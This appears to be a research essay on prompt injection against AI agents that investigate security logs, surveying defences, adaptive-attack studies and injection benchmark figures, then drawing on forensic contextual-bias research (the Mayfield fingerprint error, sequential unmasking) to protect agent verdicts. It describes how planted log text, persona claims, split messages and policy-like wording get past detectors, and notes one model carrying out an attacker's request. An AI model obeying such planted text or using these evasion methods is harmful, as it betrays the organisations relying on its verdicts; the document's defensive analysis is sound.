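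Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's standing instructions rank highest, the user's requests come next, and the model should not follow instructions in text that arrives through a tool, such as a log entry. The developer trains the model on many conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini this way, its score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95.

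An instruction hierarchy depends on the model recognising where a passage comes from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by how the passage sounds. Persona attacks and forged formats exploit this weakness by making a log entry sound as if it came from an administrator or the surrounding software. A hierarchy also offers little protection against planted claims, because a model can treat a claim as true without violating the hierarchy.

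A detector is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads the incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injection, so the investigating model does not have to be changed. Shah tested detectors from Microsoft, Google and the firm Protect AI on LogJack's 32 planted commands. Google's caught none, and the other two caught one each. Amazon's did not inspect text returned by tools. All the detectors that could be tested this way recognised the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log, so the timestamps and error messages seem to have made the commands look routine.

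That suggests giving the detector each field by itself, but Karanjai and colleagues got past this sort of filter by dividing the text among several entries. To catch the divided message, a detector has to read the entries together and find it among genuine log text.

### When the attacker adapts

Most tests of these defences use a fixed collection of attacks, often written by other researchers before the defence existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. They tried to break twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content.

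In the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, a program proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts, and in another, the attacking model learns from the scores. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

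Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against adapted attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors, including Google's, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

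The texts that worked tended not to conflict with what the defence enforced or checked for. Against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, a successful text presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete first. The repetition then only gave the agent more reason to complete that step. Texts that got past detectors often read like routine notes about company policy, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine notes. The fictitious procedure that fooled GPT-4o in Shah's test was of the same type.

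Intruders may succeed even though they rarely have the advantages Nasr and colleagues assumed, such as plenty of computing power and access to the detector's confidence score. Somebody writing in a company's log usually gets no reply at all, but the people in the competition had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario the study examined. An intruder can also rehearse on a commercial model at home, as Tenet's researchers did with their two agents. Some successes are visible from outside too. For example, anybody can look up whether a domain has changed servers.

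The objection is stronger for planted text that aims only at a wrong verdict, because the intruder may never learn whether the agent closed the alert and so has little feedback to work from. It is also uncertain how closely an intruder's own copy of the agent would match the company's prompts and tools, and none of these studies measured this.

### Current figures for frontier models

Since Nasr and colleagues published their study in October 2025, developers have used adaptive attacks much more in training. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses its attacks to train new models. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In the earlier study, people had done better than the automated search, so the improvement in automated attacks also helps attackers with access to good models.

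The training has greatly improved results on OpenAI's own tests. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a 0.21% failure rate for the new flagship. OpenAI also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. A company that processes thousands of alerts a day may well prefer the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, but that model has a higher failure rate of 2.87%, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

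Anthropic's models have improved to a similar degree. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks with adaptive attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark.

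The old results for gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 are therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would obey a log entry. Single-attempt rates also understate the risk, because an intruder can make many attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some targets resist the attack however often the attacker tries.

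The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives a thousand independent attempts an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so a rate of 0.21% may still matter. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the true chance could be much lower, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. Not all the newer models get worse so quickly with repeated attempts. Mythos Preview's rate was still near zero after a hundred.

Independent testers have continued to find attacks that work. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that a commissioned test of a Claude Code setting found no successful attacks in 720 runs, but the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor's benchmark built around office work, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4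 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked.

Developers may also overestimate how varied their training attacks are. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on attacks from each of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but in three of the four set-ups, the model trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. At worst, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. When they rewarded a tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their text over around 250 tries still succeeded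 in up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

All these tests measure whether an agent did something the attacker wanted. None of the headline figures measures how often a false statement in a log changes a verdict. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This finding comes from an audit of the model's general behaviour, not a test with planted evidence, but it is relevant because persona attacks consist of such claims. In Canale's simulated alerts, too, a current model ignored every fixed instruction but was still misled by some of the cover stories.

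### What these defences are good for

Narisetty and colleagues distinguish between a defence that offers no guarantee and one that usually fails, a distinction that both sides of this debate tend to blur. A defence inside the model offers no guarantee because training cannot ensure that the model will always refuse. But the model may still refuse nearly every time, which is very useful to a company whose attackers mostly reuse text they found online.

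These defences also leave the evidence intact, so an agent that has learned to disregard orders in a log can still read the whole log and use the relevant parts. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Detectors may be more useful to an investigator than to an ordinary assistant. An assistant that flags an email has to decide whether to withhold it, and withholding a genuine email inconveniences the user. An investigator can keep the flagged log entry and treat the flag as a finding, since honest visitors have little reason to address an AI in their user agent. Koi's scanner caught the malicious npm package this way. Treating flags as findings also makes planting a thousand variants riskier for the intruder, because every failed attempt stays in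 the log and any one of them may reveal the intrusion.

A verdict is vulnerable when it depends on the model correctly judging a false claim in the logs. Even with a warning in the prompt, the model has to discount something it has already read. Forensic scientists have found that people can't reliably do this, even when they know the information may bias them. If the agent can also close alerts or change settings, the company relies on the model's judgement for every such action unless it enforces limits outside the model.

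Pandey and Bhujang suggest recording which field each piece of text came from and requiring the model to cite the fields it relied on whenever it judges something harmless. They would also bar it from recommending no action unless a program can check the supporting evidence. In the web-server case, the model would have to cite the user-agent field as its source for the claim that the activity was an authorised test, and an analyst could see at once that the visitor had written that text.

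## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the study of contextual bias

A persona attack changes how a model reads the rest of a log entry. Background information can affect human examiners similarly, even when nobody means to mislead them. In one of the best-documented examples, the FBI matched a fingerprint to the wrong man.

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes the FBI's response in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). An FBI examiner named Green searched a database of millions of fingerprints for one of the Spanish prints, and the software returned 20 candidates. Green concluded that the print came from one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a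 lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew Green's conclusion, agreed, and so did Wieners, the head of the unit.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. A court-appointed expert also matched the print to him. On 19 May, according to the Inspector General, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI apologised.

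### How the reasoning became circular

Fingerprint examiners compare the places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. The FBI's method required them to analyse the crime-scene print by itself before comparing it with a suspect's. The order matters because a crime-scene print is often smudged, while a print police take from a suspect is usually clear. An examiner who has already seen the clear print knows which features to look for in the smudged one.

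Green marked seven features of the crime-scene print for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print. In *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the review's chapter on the error, the Inspector General compared those marks with Green's later ones and with Daoud's fingerprint. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed five of the seven marks. He changed three splits to ridge endings and one ending to a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. The changes made the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's, but Green's first reading was right in four of the five cases.

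The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. Ten features of the crime-scene print roughly fitted both, and other examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. But Green listed 15 similarities with Mayfield's print, and the other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Those five were in blurred areas or at the edge of the crime-scene print, and Green had marked none of them before seeing Mayfield's print.

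The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The ten similarities suggested that Mayfield had left the print. If he had, a smudge where one of his ridges ended was probably a ridge ending too. Green then counted it as further evidence that Mayfield had left the print. Fifteen similarities seemed much more convincing than ten, although the last five had come from Mayfield's own print.

The examiners treated smaller details in the same way. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots very persuasive, though they appeared in the military's rolled print of Mayfield's finger and not in a flat impression of the same finger made that day. Green began looking for details this small only once he was comparing the prints. He and Wieners counted the details that matched as evidence and attributed the rest to distortion. The upper left of the crime-scene print didn't match Mayfield's, so they decided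 it came from a separate touch, possibly by somebody else.

No FBI rule required Green to record his first analysis, and none prevented him from changing it. He told investigators that he normally ignored his original marks when he compared prints, so he never had to explain why the marks had been wrong. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before they compare it with anything.

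### Which information misled the examiners

Mayfield's own print misled Green, who needed it for the comparison but used it too early. Mayfield's religion did not cause the original mistake, because the laboratory didn't know it when Green made the match. The file showed Mayfield's name, an arrest record and that the military had taken his fingerprints.

Outside experts convened by the FBI also blamed the pressure of a terrorism case. The Inspector General was less sure, because Green had searched for seven other prints from the same case under the same pressure without finding a match. The court-appointed expert's error also suggests that the prints were similar enough to mislead a careful examiner outside the FBI.

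The database made such a coincidence more likely. It returns the closest prints among millions, so if the right person isn't in it, the examiner gets the people whose prints are easiest to mistake for his. One panel member had spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated such errors, and all but one of the 25 to 30 mistaken identifications he had seen began with a computer search. An AI investigator has a similar problem when it searches millions of log lines for the ones most like a known attack.

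By the time the Spanish police disagreed with the match, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his former client. The Inspector General concluded that this information likely contributed to their failure to reconsider. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have checked the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine adverts.

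### Experiments on working examiners

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to mislead other examiners. They recruited five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unknown time in the next year. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who didn't know about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

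A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts were told to ignore this and judge only the prints. One again called the pair a match, three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Dror and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few people and used an unusually strong story. They point out that even if another 45 experts had all kept their original answers, nearly a tenth of the total would still have changed theirs. The study also had no control group of experts who re-examined their old prints without hearing the story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no particular reason, and because every pair had originally been judged a match, any inconsistency had to show up as a move away from a match.

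In Thornton's test of code reviewers, Llama 3.3 changed its verdicts in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. The design of the 2006 study could not have shown such a pattern. But ordinary inconsistency seems unlikely to explain why three out of five experts reversed a definite match, so the story probably had a real effect.

A sample containing DNA from several people leaves room for judgement, even though DNA analysis has a reputation for being more objective. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used such a sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in a plea bargain, and the prosecution needed evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts, who knew about the case, reported that they could not exclude one of the men as a source of the DNA.

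Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts. All 17 worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so the study is good evidence that competent analysts can disagree about a DNA mixture. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the researchers did not randomly choose which analysts heard about the case, and the original analysts may have differed in some other way, such as their training.

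Sunde and Dror's 2021 experiment is closest to the work of an AI investigator. They gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, from a case about leaked confidential information, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*. One group also received information suggesting that the suspect was innocent, another received weak signs of guilt, and a third received strong signs of guilt. A control group received no context beyond the basic scenario.

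The researchers checked the examiners' reports for 11 traces that someone with basic skills could have found. No examiner found all 11, and only 8% found eight or more. Examiners who had reason to suspect guilt found more traces than those who had reason to think the suspect was innocent.

Context apparently affected how thoroughly the examiners searched, as well as how they interpreted what they found. An incomplete search is difficult to catch, because examiners can't report a trace they never noticed. Google's triage agent could make the same mistake, since it stops investigating when an alert looks low-risk at first. Examiners in Sunde and Dror's study were also inconsistent in what they noticed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded, so contextual bias was only one of their problems.

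### Objections to the research

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) reports that a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. The effect is evidently widespread, but the count does not measure how often it changes the result of an ordinary case.

The effect of context depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, an emotional story made students more likely to see a match between unclear fingerprints, but it had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. Experimenters who want to see people change their minds have a reason to choose difficult items, so their results may exaggerate how much context matters in routine work.

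The Open University's *CSI*, an article based on a review of this research, criticises studies for small samples, missing control groups and failing to measure accuracy. Accuracy matters because an examiner who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. Curley and colleagues showed 195 members of the public short videos that imitated CCTV footage, then asked them to decide whether a face belonged to the person they had just seen. Before some of the decisions, participants read a statement that the face did or did not match. When the face did match, a statement saying so made them more accurate, faster and more confident. Being better at recognising faces did not reduce the influence of the statements.

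Researchers at The Open University think it is premature to remove context from forensic work, since context might help examiners reach the right answer. But even a true confession causes trouble if it influences a fingerprint examiner, because a court may then count it twice. Suppose a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, and an independent fingerprint match would multiply them by ten again, for a hundredfold increase. If the examiner would have reported a match after any confession, the match adds nothing and the odds rise only tenfold, but the jury sees a confession and a match in both cases.

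*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes a mathematical model by Thompson that supports this concern. In the model, irrelevant information makes examiners willing to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

This is a good reason to keep a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but someone still has to weigh all the evidence together. An AI investigator often does both jobs. It might need to judge what a file shows without knowing what anyone thinks of the suspect, and then use everything it knows to decide whether there was a break-in.

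### Why experience and effort are not enough

In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) attributes contextual bias to how people normally think. The brain can't fully process everything that reaches it, so expectations help determine what a person notices and how they interpret it. This is usually useful, and much of it happens unconsciously.

Experts depend heavily on such expectations. They know which details usually matter and recognise familiar patterns quickly, so they may pay less attention to anything that doesn't fit. Dror therefore thinks experience can make people more biased. Trying hard to ignore information doesn't reliably help and can backfire, because the effort may keep the information in mind.

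Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. People are poor at noticing their own biases, and an examiner who accepts that irrelevant information affects judgement still can't tell how much it has affected a particular conclusion. In the 2006 study, the experts knew they were supposed to ignore the Madrid story, but four of the five changed their answers.

The fifth expert's consistency led Dror and colleagues to suggest that better selection, training and procedures might help. In the 2025 paper, Dror puts more emphasis on keeping irrelevant information away from examiners. They now receive a good deal of it. For example, more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. Dror also warns against assuming that AI will solve the problem, because software can have its own biases.

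### How bias spreads through an investigation

Dror, Morgan and colleagues, in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, distinguish two ways that bias can spread. In one, the bias cascade, the same irrelevant information influences several stages of an investigation. This can happen when the person who collects evidence at a crime scene also analyses it in the laboratory and remembers details about the suspect that are irrelevant to the analysis.

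In a bias snowball, earlier information influences one person's conclusion, which then influences other people. Suppose an examiner comparing a bite mark with a suspect's teeth knows that DNA from the bite matched the suspect. The examiner may then see a resemblance that isn't there. The next expert hears that both the DNA and the bite mark match, and the case seems stronger even though the bite mark match depended on the DNA match.

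Both could easily happen with a team of AI agents. In the web-server example, the attacker wrote that the activity was an authorised test. If the first agent copies this into its case summary, the claim can influence every agent that reads the summary, as in a bias cascade. It becomes a snowball if a second agent uses the claim to classify the attacker's commands as harmless. A third agent then sees what look like two separate reasons to close the alert, the authorised test and the harmless commands, but both come from the same line in the log. A single agent could make this mistake too, because it rereads its earlier conclusions in its context window at every step.

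### What carries over to a language model

Dror's explanation is about human brains, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models. But an agent can still easily repeat Green's mistake. It may receive the evidence together with a theory about it, and unless the agent recorded its findings before seeing the theory, nobody can check whether the theory changed them.

Some of the experiments on planted text also test for framing effects, changes in judgement caused by how someone presents the same facts. Thornton's misleading comments had little effect on models that could check them against the code, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru's worked by making claims the models couldn't check. This resembles the finding that context affects people most when the evidence is unclear.

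Warnings may work better on models than on people, at least for some tasks. Pandey and Bhujang's tags and warning made persona attacks on classification much less successful but barely helped with summaries.

A human examiner who has heard about a confession can't forget it, but a developer can restart a model without the confession. The developer can also run the same evidence many times with and without a piece of context and measure how much the model's verdict changes. To run a similar test on five people, Dror and colleagues needed old case files and experts who had agreed to be tested secretly.

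An attacker makes the problem worse than ordinary contextual bias, which is mostly unintended. Mayfield's fingerprint misled Green through an unlucky coincidence, turned up by a database search of millions of prints. Someone attacking an AI investigator can deliberately search for misleading text. The bias experiments don't measure how often people would be wrong if somebody had optimised the context to mislead them.

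Contextual bias changed the fingerprint experts' opinions, but planted instructions may also lead a model with tools to carry out an attacker's order, even when its assessment of the evidence is correct. Gemma-4-12b, for example, sent the web request despite suspecting an attack.

Keeping irrelevant information away from an examiner works best when someone can separate it from the evidence. A laboratory can send a fingerprint to an examiner without mentioning a suspect's confession. Dror accepts that this isn't always possible. A pathologist performing an autopsy will see the dead person's race, for instance, but a colleague could examine the X-rays without knowing it. An AI investigator's evidence can be just as hard to separate, because the attacker's claim about an authorised test is part of the log entry the agent has to examine.

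## Case managers and linear sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories have two main ways of controlling what an examiner knows. A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides which information the examiner receives, and sequential unmasking determines when the examiner receives it. Both require someone to decide what the examiner needs.

### What counts as relevant

The US National Commission on Forensic Science drew up a test for whether information is task-relevant, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) expresses it in terms of probability. A fingerprint examiner judges how likely the visible features of a crime-scene print (E) would be if the suspect left it (H) and if somebody else did (A). Background information (C) is task-relevant if it changes either likelihood, meaning that p(E|H,C) differs from p(E|H) or p(E|A,C)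 differs from p(E|A).

A print's having come from a curved surface is relevant to the examiner, because the curve may have distorted the ridges even if the suspect left the print. A confession is not relevant, because it doesn't change how likely the observed ridges would be if the suspect left the print, or if someone else did. It does make the suspect more likely to have left the print, but weighing that is the court's job.

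The same information can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. Suppose an AI investigator has to find out whether someone ran commands through a company's web server. Whether the company authorised the activity is irrelevant to that question, because a hired tester's commands leave the same traces as an intruder's. But authorisation does matter when deciding whether the activity was an attack. An agent asked only whether there was an attack has to answer both questions at once, and a claim about authorisation may then affect how it reads the traces.

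### The case manager

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018), an overview of research on bloodstain and handwriting analysis, describes the case-manager model, in which the manager can know everything about the case but the examiner receives only what the analysis requires.

The laboratory can still use relevant background information. In the DNA procedure that Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Sequential Unmasking*, the case manager uses it to decide what to test and how, since the material under a stain may affect how the laboratory should extract the DNA. The manager can supervise the work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. Only the analyst who interprets the profile has to work without the background information.

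Case managers can accidentally reveal information they are meant to withhold, so Krane and colleagues suggest an "information firewall" between them and the analysts. Examiners can also influence each other when they hand over a case. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, give the example of an examiner who tells the next one that a print is an easy identification, or that the investigating officer needs a name quickly.

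Ordinary software could do part of a case manager's job for an AI investigator. It could withhold an alert's severity score and earlier agents' verdicts, and it would never mention them by accident, as a person might. But a case manager can't withhold evidence the examiner has to examine. Mayfield's own fingerprint misled the FBI's examiner, and a relevance filter would not have removed it.

### Changing the order

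Sequential unmasking withholds necessary but potentially biasing information from the examiner for as long as possible. Krane and colleagues designed the procedure for DNA analysis, where the biasing information is the suspect's profile.

A DNA profile lists the alleles, or genetic variants, that the laboratory finds at certain places in the genome. A crime-scene sample may contain alleles from several people, and the test may miss some alleles if there is little DNA. Before seeing anyone's profile, the analyst identifies the alleles in the sample, estimates how many people contributed, and judges how likely the test is to have missed any alleles. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude them.

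Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and uses the remaining alleles to draw conclusions about the unknown person. The laboratory calculates how common matching profiles are in the population. It records all this before comparing the sample with the suspect's profile.

By then the analyst has committed to what would count as a match and how much a match would mean. Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories can work this way, because they already do whenever they search a database for an unknown person's DNA and have no suspect whose profile could influence them.

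### Restricting later changes

Under the 2008 procedure, examiners could revise their first interpretation as much as they liked after seeing the reference material, as long as they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued that this was too lenient, since documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Forbidding all changes would be too strict, because examiners sometimes notice a real mistake when they see the reference material.

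Their alternative, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), starts the same way. The examiner studies the trace, the material from the crime scene, and documents its features before seeing any reference material. The examiner also records how confident they are in each judgement, for example by marking clear features green, less certain ones yellow and questionable ones red. The examiner then sees the reference material and may revise the analysis only within set limits.

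The 2015 proposal lets laboratories choose the limits on changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of all the features. It could let examiners add features but not delete any. Or it could base the rules on the recorded confidence, so that examiners could revise tentative judgements fairly easily but would need a colleague's blind review to change confident ones, or could not change those at all.

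These limits would prevent different mistakes. A cap might have stopped the FBI examiner in the Mayfield case, who changed five of his seven original marks. A rule allowing only additions would have blocked those changes but still allowed him to add the false similarities he first noticed after seeing Mayfield's print.

Confidence ratings can also identify difficult prints early. If an examiner marks most of a print as questionable, the laboratory can have several people analyse it independently and agree on its features before any of them sees a suspect's print.

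LSU now has an entry in the forensic lexicon published by NIST, the US standards agency. Dror says the FBI laboratory also put more emphasis on a linear approach after the Mayfield error.

### How the Dutch police do it

The Dutch national police have built much of this procedure into their fingerprint software. Gibb and Riemen describe the system, which Riemen manages. The person who registers a crime-scene print knows about the case and decides how much effort the print deserves. The examiners who then work on it see only a case number, an identifier for the print and the name of the unit that submitted it. They also don't handle cases from their own region, so they are less likely to have heard about the crime.

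When the software finds a possible match, an examiner begins with the crime-scene print alone and marks its features in green, yellow or red. The examiner must lock this analysis before opening the reference print. The two prints then appear side by side, and the examiner looks for the marked features in the reference print. If the examiner notices another feature in the crime-scene print only with the help of the reference print, the examiner marks it in blue so that anyone reading the file can see how it was found.

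A second examiner repeats the whole process without access to the first one's work. If they disagree, the police can bring in three more examiners, who analyse the print separately before discussing it. If those three can't agree, the most conservative opinion prevails.

Some potentially biasing information still reaches examiners. The list of possible matches omits names but includes the software's similarity scores. Examiners may also pay less attention to candidates further down the list. The police have considered removing the scores and shuffling the list.

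Gibb and Riemen present the system as a benchmark for other forces. Their description shows that a national police force can run such a process in daily work, with software enforcing the order. They don't compare error rates from before and after its introduction, so their description doesn't establish how many mistakes the process prevents.

### Ordering information when there is nothing to compare

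LSU suits fingerprints and DNA because the examiner compares a trace with a reference sample. A digital forensic examiner may have no reference sample, only thousands of files and several accounts of what happened. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, which applies to any kind of forensic decision and orders information by three criteria. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns those criteria into a worksheet.

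Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion, objectivity is how consistently different examiners would interpret it, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. The examiner should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Operation makalu air crash*, which applies the method to identifying victims by their teeth, ranks a photograph ahead of a dental chart because the chart is usually less objective.

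A case manager or examiner rates each item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with high scores for information that should come late or not at all. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings based on earlier experiments. A suspect's confession gets 5 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, so a fingerprint examiner should probably never hear about it. A crime-scene sample normally gets 1, 3 and 1 on the same criteria. The worksheet also has space to explain the ratings and describe any precautions.

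The ratings are judgements, and experts can disagree about them. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. They could start with a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it, or the suspect's statement. The most popular order, chosen by 19, was the transcript, then the video, then the suspect's statement. Another 16 put the video before the transcript and also left the suspect's statement until last. Some preferred the video because it was the most accurate record, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The criteria don't settle the order, because the video is more objective but may also be more biasing.

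Delaying information that an examiner needs can do harm. *Letter to the Editor re* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021), a letter about LSU-E, discusses the death of George Floyd, whom a police officer had pinned down by the neck for nine minutes. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the widely circulated video before the autopsy. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are an essential starting point that nobody should withhold. Dror and Kukucka had themselves acknowledged that sequential unmasking could impede such an investigation.

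### Evidence that the order helps

In a published reply to the original proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody could tell whether adopting the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed but thought it would be foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to such a widespread human tendency. They added that scientists in most fields already use blind procedures when they rely on subjective judgement.

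Another critic, Brent Ostrum, checked the studies they had cited and found that several had tested only students. Another of the studies, which tested 180 mental health professionals assessing insanity defences, had found no significant bias. Research on working examiners has grown since then, but it mostly shows that context can change their decisions, not that a particular procedure makes those decisions more accurate.

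A later experiment, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of order directly. Its results suggest that order alone is not enough. The 252 participants, recruited through a professional organisation of medical examiners, each received four cases of death from a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the accompanying story and scene photographs suggested suicide to some participants and homicide to others. Half the groups received the autopsy photographs first and half received the story first. All participants gave a verdict after each stage.

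The story largely determined the final verdicts. Participants with a suicide story gave 153 verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide, and those with a homicide story gave 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. Participants changed 16.3% of their verdicts when they saw the autopsy photographs after the story, and 45.4% when they read the story after the photographs.

Seeing the autopsy evidence first therefore did not protect the final verdict. Among participants given a suicide story, it may even have increased the story's influence. Those who saw the photographs first ended with 94 verdicts of suicide and 5 of homicide, compared with 59 and 20 for those who read the story first. Participants gave no answer in many cases, so this difference may not be reliable, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the objective evidence first reduced bias.

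The participants were not necessarily wrong to rely on the story. A gunshot wound often can't show who fired, and deciding between suicide and homicide usually requires some knowledge of the circumstances. But because their first verdicts were recorded before they got the story, anyone reviewing the case can see that the story changed the verdicts and can ask how trustworthy it was. In the first case, 22 participants in one group called the death a homicide and two called it a suicide based on the autopsy photographs alone. After the suicide story, three called it a homicide and 28 called it a suicide.

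The experiment did not limit how far participants could depart from their first verdict. LSU adds such limits, so these results don't refute it, but they suggest that the limits may matter more than the order.

### Whether context makes examiners more accurate

Curley and colleagues objected in 2020 that even task-irrelevant information can help examiners. If an eyewitness has identified the suspect, the suspect is more likely to be guilty, so an examiner who leans towards a match will probably be right more often.

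Thompson accepts that this can happen but argues that it may still make the courts less accurate. To show how, Thompson uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. Prints from the same finger usually look more similar than prints from different people, but the two ranges of similarity overlap. An examiner declares a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more true matches but also more false ones.

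Thompson estimated the threshold for declaring a match from a large study of fingerprint examiners. On a scale where prints from different people have an average similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold was about 2.97. At that threshold, examiners were about 500 times more likely to declare a match if the prints came from the same finger than if they didn't. This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the match as evidence.

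Suppose hearing about a confession makes an examiner slightly more willing to declare a match. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cuts the likelihood ratio to around 250, and each further drop of a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halves it. At a threshold of 2, the examiner recognises 88% of true matches but wrongly matches about 2.2% of prints from different people, and the ratio is 38.7. The court hears the same word, "identification", in every case and can't tell which threshold the examiner used.

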